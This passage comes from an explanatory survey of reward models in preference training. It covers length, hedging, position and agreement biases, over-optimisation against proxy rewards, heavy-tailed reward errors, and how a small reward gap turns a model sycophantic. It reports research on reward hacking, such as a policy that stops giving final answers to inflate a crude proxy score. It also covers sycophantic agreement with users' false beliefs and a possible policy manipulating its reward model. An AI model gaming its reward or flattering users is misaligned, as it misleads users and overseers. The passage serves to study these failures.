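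| Reward model | Concise correct (%) | Verbose correct (%) | Verbose correct, after correction (%) | Loss from hedging (points) | Favours user's wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
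| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

The older model is biased towards long answers. It could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, and its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions came almost entirely from their length. Once the correction removed the length signal, its accuracy fell back to chance. The four newer models have the opposite bias, because their developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to stop the models from rewarding length. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points when the correct solution was verbose. Padding might justify a lower score, but hardly one low enough to rank a correct solution below a wrong one.

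On the general answers in RewardBench 2, all four newer reward models gave longer answers higher scores on average, with correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47. On maths problems, the same models gave longer answers lower scores when correctness was held fixed. A positive correlation between length and score is therefore poor evidence of a length bias.

#### Uncertainty and position

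To test for a bias against uncertainty, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. This order allows a small penalty for hedging a correct answer, but the penalties they measured were often large enough to put wrong answers above correct ones. On multiple-choice maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated plainly 0.7% of the time. The other models mostly behaved similarly, although AllenAI-Llama-8B scored hedged wrong answers higher than plain ones in 62.6% of cases on one set of questions. Crowdworkers tend to overlook errors in assertive answers, which would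 produce training labels that teach this bias.

The correction worked well here, reducing the average loss from hedging to less than two points in every model and turning it into a slight advantage in DeBERTa. After the correction, the reward models still favoured the plain version on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, but usually favoured the hedged version where they ranked them wrongly. Their internal states evidently contained some information about how likely an answer was to be right, which the bias against hedging had hidden.

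Position bias means that a reward model's accuracy depends on where the correct option appears in a list. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option. On multiple-choice maths, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions, which the correction reduced to 4.3. The newer models tended to favour the first option over the last, but by smaller amounts, and the correction was less reliable for them. On the same questions, it barely changed Skywork-Llama-8B's standard deviation, which went from 7.6 to 7.7 points.

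#### Agreement and style

To test for agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, meaning that it gave the right option the highest score. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models gave it the highest score 23.7% to 63.3% of the time. DeBERTa's rate needs some caution because a weak model gets some questions right by luck. Part of its apparent agreement may be a different guess the second time.

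The correction did not solve this problem. On one set of questions, it reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, agreement with a user's correct suggestion also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on the maths questions, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

The likely reason is that the probe separates agreement from disagreement, whether the user is right or wrong. The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could tell justified from unjustified agreement using the reward models' internal states. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for telling verbose from concise solutions. There seems to be no simple way to remove unjustified agreement without also removing agreement with users who are right,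 which is useful.

Fein and colleagues put sensitivity to particular language models' writing styles in the same difficult group. They measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model compared with several others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This is weaker evidence than the length test because it does not hold quality fixed, so text typical of that model might just be better.

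The correction cost little in general accuracy. Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered the average on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. It also brought only small practical gains. When each reward model chose among 64 solutions to a maths problem, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other model moved by more than 0.2 points. (Whether removing one bias makes room for another is a question about repairs in general.)

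### Measuring fidelity

Researchers usually measure a reward model's fidelity by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Accuracy depends on which pairs they use and who decides which answer is better, so *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The first consists of the 16,038 human comparisons. The second has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, and a program has marked every answer as correct or incorrect. The 32 answers to a prompt come from a single language model, so the reward model has to rank similar answers with the mistakes that such a model naturally makes, which is close to what it does during training.

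The researchers then checked whether the benchmark predicts how well a policy performs after training with a given reward model. They used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same 8,000 prompts and 16 candidate answers per prompt. They put the trained copies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes. The copy trained with the best reward model got a rating of 1216, against 1178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine copies scored between 1172 and 1176, so their training brought no improvement that users could see.

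Accuracy on the human comparisons predicted these ratings better than any other measure, including accuracy on the checked answers. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the final ratings. Scores on RewardBench, an older test, correlated negatively with the ratings. A reward model's accuracy on its worst category of prompts also predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. But the study tested only nine reward models, so the true correlation for its benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers had also picked the nine partly for their high scores on RewardBench, which makes the negative result for that test weaker evidence against it.

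A more basic limit of this experiment is that the ratings come from votes on the same website that supplied the human comparisons. A reward model that favours the same surface features as the voters would do well on both, and the experiment can't show whether a good result reflects those features or real quality. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, the human comparisons became slightly less predictive, while the checked answers predicted the ratings as well as before. For a developer who wants correct answers more than popular ones, the checked answers are probably the better guide, even though they correlate less with the votes.

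### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, not on how much higher it is. Razin and colleagues show that the size of that gap can determine how fast a policy learns. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to answers sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference between two such scores.

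A policy can only learn from differences. In the simplest case, where each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty changes that parameter in proportion to

probability of the answer × (its score − the average score).

If all likely answers score close to the average, each training update changes the policy very little. Suppose the policy gives a correct and an incorrect answer equal probability. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.505 and 0.495. Both rank the correct answer higher, so both are perfectly accurate, but the variance of the reward is 0.25 for the first and 0.000025 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to this variance to the power −1/3. The second model's variance is 10,000 times smaller, so its minimum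 time is about 22 times longer.

They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the policy arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one improves it quickly. The inaccurate model only has to give one good answer a very high score. The proof assumes the simple case above and that each update is calculated exactly, so they also tested the idea on real language models.

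In one experiment, a public reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold reward model, in place of human judgement. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters was then trained on several other reward models. One kept ArmoRM's rankings but compressed its scores, so it was perfectly accurate, and its scores had a variance of 0.111. Another agreed with ArmoRM on only 66.0% of pairs of the policy's answers, but its scores had a variance of 0.630. The policy's ArmoRM score rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy even raised the ArmoRM score more than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, this advantage disappeared, and the ArmoRM score levelled off earlier with the proxies and could start to fall.

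Across these reward models, the early gain in ArmoRM score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and −0.40 with accuracy alone. The last figure depends heavily on the artificial model with compressed scores. ArmoRM is also not ground truth, and it ranked only 61% of checked pairs correctly in the tests by Frick and colleagues. This doesn't affect the argument about speed, which would hold for any target.

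These results are compatible with the finding that accuracy best predicted users' ratings, because the training methods differed. Frick and colleagues used each reward model to pick a preferred and a rejected answer, then trained on those pairs with direct preference optimisation. That procedure uses only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them, so reward variance could not have mattered. Best-of-n sampling also uses only the order, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

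Multiplying the scores by ten would increase the variance a hundredfold, but in the objective with a KL penalty it would also have the same effect as multiplying τ by ten, with the risks of greater optimisation pressure. Variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may separate one policy's likely answers well and another's badly. In a second experiment with public reward models and several policies, the best reward model differed between policies.

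A strong preference for length spreads out a reward model's scores as much as a strong preference for correct answers does, so high variance is not a sign of quality. In the second experiment, the reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it made the largest gains in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, they did not make the largest gains in ArmoRM's score.

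## What happens when a model is optimised hard against a reward model

If a developer keeps training a policy against a reward model, the policy's score usually continues to rise while the quality of its answers levels off and then falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

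Goodhart's law does not specify how much optimisation is too much. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this carefully for language models.

### A reward model in the human's place

Measuring the decline with human raters would take a very large number of judgements, because researchers would have to check quality at many points during training, and neighbouring points differ only slightly. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with a *gold reward model*, the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and treated its score as the true quality of an answer.

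The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Like the reward models in ordinary RLHF, the proxies learned only from which answer was preferred. The researchers then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the proxy score and the gold score.

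The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then declined, while the proxy score went on rising. Two short formulas describe the gain in gold score over the base policy, where d is the square root of K:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β are fitted to the curves separately for each method. Roughly, α determines how fast the gains come at the start, and β how quickly they erode. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried fitted worse.

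The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000. When the experiment was then extended to n = 60,000, the formula predicted the new results well. This is better evidence than a close fit to existing data, since one can usually find some curve that fits.

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. The best-of-n gain then peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where K = d² = 4 nats. Since K = ln n − (n − 1)/n, a developer reaches this peak by choosing the best of about 147 answers.

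| n | K (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The peak is fairly flat, so a developer who overshoots it somewhat loses little. The first 16 answers also provide 90% of the gain. But a developer can't detect the decline from the proxy score, which grew roughly in proportion to d in the experiments. At d = 4, where the whole gain has disappeared, the proxy score would be about twice as high as at the peak.

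Few developers would sample 24 million answers to one prompt, but reinforcement learning can move much further from the base policy. With the same two constants, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = 20, or about 400 nats, and returns to zero at d = 55. The real constants differ between the methods, so these figures illustrate only the curve's shape, which rises for longer and falls more gently. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of K, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

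### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every size of proxy, and only β shrank as the proxy grew. At d = 1 the logarithm in the formula is zero, so the predicted gain is α regardless of β. A developer who compared a small and a large reward model early in training might therefore see no difference between them.

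Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to it.

The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same K, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, even though a larger policy might have exploited the proxy's faults sooner. The researchers compared only two policies, both small by current standards.

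Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, developers' standard safeguard against over-optimisation, did no more for the gold score than stopping training early would have. They ran most of their reinforcement learning without the penalty. When they added it, the policy settled at a smaller K, but its gold score at any given K was no better. The penalty did raise the *proxy* score at a given K, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

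### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. If a developer selects answers that score a certain amount above average on the proxy, their expected gold score is above average by only a fraction of that amount:

variance of the gold score / (variance of the gold score + variance of the noise).

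With equal variances the fraction is one half, so answers that score 4 points above average on the proxy are on average 2 points better. With this kind of error, the improvement is smaller than the proxy score indicates, but harder selection always increases it. The measured gold scores fell, so another kind of error must be involved.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where shortcuts such as length no longer predict quality. They interpret β mainly as the effect of these failures, and think noise makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy score.

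They also mention that a policy could actively manipulate its reward model. They consider their own models too weak to do this, but warn that the fitted curves may not hold for models that can.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation fits the policy to the comparisons without first training a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether over-optimisation still occurs with this method and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use other loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

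The models' win rates rose and then fell as K grew. With a loose constraint, the models often did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the training data, then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest declined little or not at all when trained with IPO.

The reinforcement-learning formula from the earlier study also fitted these results, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in K. But a quadratic curve in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact equation.

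A small example in the paper shows how the problem can arise without a separate reward model. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset contains two comparisons. One rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. If the base policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. This is true of a policy that gives A and B 50% each, but also of one that gives them 5% each and C the other 90%, although no rater has looked at C.

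A real prompt has a practically unlimited number of answers like C. In a toy problem with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data. When they corrected for length in training on the summaries, the decline remained and may have got worse. Length therefore can't have been the only feature the models were exploiting.

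### When a KL penalty fails

Early stopping would be an adequate safeguard if keeping the policy close to the base policy ensured that the score remained a good guide to quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether it does depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors.

The reward is V + X, where V is an answer's true quality and X is the error. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a familiar example, since crashes and large gains occur far more often than a normal distribution would predict.

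Suppose the probability that the reward model's error exceeds x is 1/x³. Under the base policy, one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. If a new policy gives such an answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy, average reward rises by at least 10, while K, the divergence from the base policy, is only about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives, 0.01% of the time, an answer with an error above 100,000, average reward still rises by at least 10, but K is just 0.0024 nats. By going further into the tail, a policy can get any increase in reward with as little divergence as one likes, without improving its ordinary answers.

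The same trick doesn't work with a light tail. If the probability of an error above x is e^(−x), answers with an error above 1,000 are so rare that producing them 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Producing answers with an error above 100,000 only 0.01% of the time gives the same average error and also requires about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed.

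The theorem about heavy tails establishes that bad policies with a tiny K exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to keep increasing both reward and K, which might still bring real improvements. They are more worried about developers who hold K near a fixed target, where they expect quality to end up close to that of the base policy, though they offer an informal argument for this rather than a proof.

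They then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. For 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores were roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward for about 13 nats of KL divergence, far less reward per nat than ordinary selection gives. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out extreme errors elsewhere.

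If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, over-optimisation shouldn't happen, yet the gold scores measured by Gao and colleagues fell. Kwa and colleagues think the errors aren't independent of quality. They describe a reward model that scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. But selecting harder for a high score still yields middling answers, because excellent answers are even rarer than middling ones with large upward errors.

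They acknowledge other possible explanations. A better search might find heavy tails in public reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy tails even though the public ones did not.

### How much more data can help

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gains depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one and derives it from a simple model.

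In this model there is a large stock of possible answers, whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each answer is relevant with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and may use them in any way, as long as the trained policy stays within K nats of a base policy whose choices are unrelated to the gold scores. The gain in average gold score is then at most

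σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. For the divergence term, a standard inequality shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy that has moved 2 nats from the base policy can therefore be at most 2σ better on average.

The M comparison pairs contain at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one brings no expected gain. At best, a policy finds the highest-scoring answer among those that are both relevant and in the data, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Replacing N with 2pM + 1, where the added 1 allows for a gain of zero, gives the second term.

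Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons raise the limit on the gain slowly. In the most favourable case, p = 1, the second term limits the gain to σ√(2 ln 600,001), or about 5.2σ, with 300,000 comparisons, and to about 5.6σ with 3 million. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the limit by about 8%. The largest K that could still be useful rises from 13.3 to 15.6 nats, so a developer with more data can optimise only slightly harder.

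Aouad and colleagues also construct a scheme whose gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when K and the amount of relevant data are both large. The scheme compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, which gives a complete ranking of that set. A result of the same form holds when the labels are noisy.

#### Testing the rule

The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them up, and used the gold model to label the pairs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n.

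For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The larger proxies gave similar results, with the first curve explaining at least 97.0%. A second method, which reweighted the sampled answers by the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, also gave similar results. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the first curve still explained 94.7% to 96.3%.

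This is good evidence that gains grow slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact rule. A curve in plain ln M did almost as well for the smallest proxy, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The constants a and b were also free, so the experiment tested the shape of the curve but not the numbers in the bound. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers gives a K of only 8.0 nats, which limits the gain to 4.0σ. With p = 1, this limit is tighter than the one from the comparisons whenever M exceeds about 1,500. If p is anywhere near 1, K set the tighter limit for most of the growth that the researchers measured, so the theorem doesn't explain that growth.

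The theory also differs from the experiment in assuming that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset. All the test answers in the experiment were new, so every gain came from the reward model's ability to generalise, which the theory represents only roughly through p. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human labels or by training a policy.

### Bias that raters share

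The gold model in this experiment both labelled the data and judged the results, so any faults it had would have gone unnoticed. The bound concerns scarce or noisy data. More comparisons help with both problems, because they cover more answers and average out random errors, but they don't correct a bias that the raters share.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes such a bias by splitting the reward into two parts:

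reward = αq + (1 − α)s.

Here q is the true quality of an answer, and s is a feature that raters reward although it has no essential connection with quality. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the reward reflects quality. (It is unrelated to the α in the fitted curves.)

If α = 0.7, quality has more than twice the weight of the other feature. A plain answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.59. A polished but worse answer with q = 0.5 and s = 0.9 gets 0.62. If the base policy writes the two equally often, the ideal policy writes the worse answer 1.35 times as often as the better one at τ = 10, and 20 times as often at τ = 100.

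As with the 60/40 split, more comparisons from the same raters would only make the two scores more precise. That precision might well make a developer confident enough to optimise harder.

### Checking the decline against known answers

A gold reward model is only a proxy for human judgement. When its score falls, the answers may not have got worse, since the gold model may score inaccurately on the unusual text that a heavily optimised policy produces. If the gold model and the proxies share weaknesses, real quality may instead fall before the gold score does. Gao and colleagues mention such correlations between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human raters. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, which removes the direct link with the training labels, but the measure of quality is still a model's preference.

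*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) used yes-or-no legal questions with known answers. It measured true performance by whether the model's final answer was correct, without a learned preference score. The proxy was deliberately crude and did not depend on correctness. It counted case citations, legal jargon and words, put the three counts on a common scale, and weighted them 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3.

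They trained Qwen3-8B, a public model with eight billion parameters, to maximise this proxy, with a small KL penalty. During training, the average proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the share of correct answers on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The average response grew from 107 to 193 words, and citations per response increased roughly tenfold.

Most of this collapse came from responses that contained no final answer. The model was instructed to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", which it did 90.0% of the time before training and 10.9% afterwards. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. But the 65.7% comes from only about 35 responses, and accuracy when the model answered fell on a smaller set of questions, so it is unclear whether the model's legal reasoning changed.

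Sahoo and Shenk prove that leaving out the answer is a best response to a proxy that does not penalise this. The missing answers in their experiment may have a more mundane cause. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit. By the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so the limit may have cut off the last line. The model would then have learned to write longer responses rather than to avoid committing itself to an answer. It was exploiting the proxy in either case, but a test with a higher limit would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

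The result partly answers the objection about gold models, because a proxy score and a checked measure of performance moved in opposite directions with no learned judge involved. It can't show how quickly a learned reward model would fail under the same pressure. The study was a single training run against a formula that gave no credit for answering the question, whereas a reward model trained on human choices would normally give some.

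## How a slight preference for agreement becomes a sycophantic model

In the 60/40 example, the reward model learned to give an answer that agreed with a user's false belief a score 0.405 points higher than one that corrected it. How often the trained model agrees with mistaken users also depends on how often the base policy agreed with them and how hard the developer optimises. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula that connects these quantities.

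### From a score gap to a change in behaviour

Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of A over a policy's answers is its rate of agreement. For the ideal policy at optimisation pressure τ, Shapira and colleagues prove that

trained rate − base rate = Cov(A, e^(τr)) / Z.

Here r is the reward, Z is the average of e^(τr), and both Z and the covariance are computed over answers from the base policy. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the base policy's agreeing answers have larger weights e^(τr), on average, than its other answers. The formula holds because the trained rate is the base policy's average of A × e^(τr), divided by Z, and subtracting the base rate leaves the covariance divided by Z. The same formula works for any other feature of an answer, such as hedging.

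Since A is either 0 or 1, the covariance reduces to a comparison of two groups:

Cov(A, e^(τr)) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

The base rate of agreement is p, the average weight of the agreeing answers is m₁, and the average weight of the corrections is m₀. Agreement increases if m₁ is larger than m₀ and decreases if m₁ is smaller.

If, for simplicity, every answer that agrees with the false belief scores 0.405 and every correction scores 0, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.405τ), or about 1.5^τ. The table shows the effect on a base policy that agrees 30% of the time and on one that agrees 1% of the time.

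| τ | Odds multiplied by | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 96% | 37% |

At τ = 5 the first model agrees with the mistaken user more often than the raters preferred agreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification almost disappears when the base policy is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. The last column shows this for weak optimisation, but strong optimisation can still make a rare behaviour common.

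Going from 30% to 76% takes a KL divergence of 0.46 nats, far less than the 4 nats at which the gold score peaked in the earlier illustration of over-optimisation. A model can therefore become very sycophantic while its answers still look much like the ones raters compared and the reward model still predicts the raters' choices accurately. Stopping training when human ratings peak would not help much, because the raters like sycophantic answers.

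Best-of-n sampling also amplifies agreement, but it depends only on how the answers rank, not on the size of the gap. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the method picks an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the n drafts agrees. With a base rate of 30%, the probability of that is 1 − 0.7^n, which is 76% for n = 4 and 99.7% for n = 16. These figures would be the same for a gap of 0.004 points as for a gap of 0.405. Real scores overlap, so the effect is normally weaker. For overlapping scores, Shapira and colleagues show that the change in agreement is n × Cov(A, U^(n−1)), where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given one.

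### When answers in a group score differently

When scores vary within a group, the average score alone no longer determines the direction of the change. As τ grows, the few highest-scoring answers dominate the average weight, and the direction can reverse. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which weak optimisation favours agreement and strong optimisation favours correction, because a few corrections score extremely well.

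The reverse case is more worrying for a developer. Suppose every correction scores 1 and every agreeing answer scores 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 3 because it is especially charming. At τ = 1, agreement falls from 30% to 16%. At τ = 5, it rises to 99%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are charming ones. A developer who tested only τ = 1 would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

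When optimisation is very weak, the change in agreement is approximately τ × Cov(A, r), so agreement rises whenever agreeing answers have the higher average reward. In the simple example with a reward gap of 0.405, this approximation gives 38.5% agreement at τ = 1, compared with an exact value of 39.1%.

### Which comparisons produce the gap

Raters' choices affect this gap through *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. Choices between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, don't reveal which group raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues summarise the mixed pairs in one number:

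B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' preferences, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, then the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections equals B. The learned reward therefore favours agreement on average if and only if B is positive. When P is 0.6 in every mixed pair, B is 0.405.

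B can be negative even if agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so obviously bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs, but B is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.09, because the logarithm gives a lot of weight to the answer that almost always loses.

However, agreement can rise even when B is negative. With these same scores, the two-group formula gives an increase in agreement from 30% to 37% at τ = 1, because the policy learns to avoid the obviously bad agreeing answers and produce more of the other agreeing answers. In this example, B correctly predicts the direction of change only when τ is below about 0.1.

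Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices, for instance if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is then at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error of the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the actual and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If these probabilities lie between 0.2 and 0.8 and the fit is off by 3 percentage points on average, the correction is 0.19. A B of 0.405 would still guarantee a reward gap in favour of agreement.

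A preference for agreement also differs from a bias towards one side of a debate. Raters could favour responses that agree with the user, whether the user thinks a policy is good or bad. A dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of user would look balanced but still teach the reward model to score agreement highly.

Raters may prefer agreement because it feels kinder, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Given the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjectured that training produces more sycophantic models when the people who write the prompts also label the answers, since those raters always share the user's misconceptions. They did not test this. The evidence on users' ratings also suggests it, but a proper test would have both the prompt writers and independent raters label the same answers.

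### How often reward models favour agreement

To find out how common the gap is in practice, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions with the user's opinion added. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think the answer is yes but aren't sure. In another type of prompt, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

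For each prompt, the researchers had a model generate 64 agreeing answers, by instructing it to support the user's stance, and 64 corrections, by instructing it to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all of them. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average score than the corrections. This rate was similar for all three reward models despite their different sizes, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

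The two instructions may also have produced answers in different styles. A reward model that rewards an encouraging tone or penalises hedging could score agreeing answers higher without responding to agreement itself. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no real mistake. One of three randomly chosen examples in the paper asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The 30–40% figure is therefore a rough estimate, and it applies to small reward models that developers of leading systems are unlikely to use.

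They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts into those where the reward model favoured agreement and those where it favoured correction, and ran best-of-n sampling on a different language model without telling it which kind of answer to give. Sycophancy rose with n on the first set and fell on the second. Because the same reward model divided the prompts and selected the answers, this result was partly to be expected. The experiment mainly shows that a gap measured on artificial answers carries over to answers a model writes naturally.

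The fall in sycophancy on the second set of prompts matters as much as the rise on the first. For most of the prompts, the reward models favoured correction on average, and harder optimisation made the model more truthful on those prompts. A developer who abandoned preference training because of sycophancy would lose this benefit.

The two effects can also cancel out in an average. Suppose agreement has a lead of 0.405 on 35% of prompts, correction has the same lead on the other 65%, and the base policy agrees 30% of the time on both. At τ = 5, agreement rises to 76% on the first set and falls to 5% on the second. The average is still 30%, so a test that measures only the average would miss the increased agreement with false beliefs on the first set. In the one comparison of trained models that Shapira and colleagues report, a public model's average rate of sycophancy was higher after reinforcement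 learning than before it.

### A penalty on agreement

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers. In the two-group example, a penalty of 0.405 exactly cancels the gap, so agreement returns to 30% at every τ.

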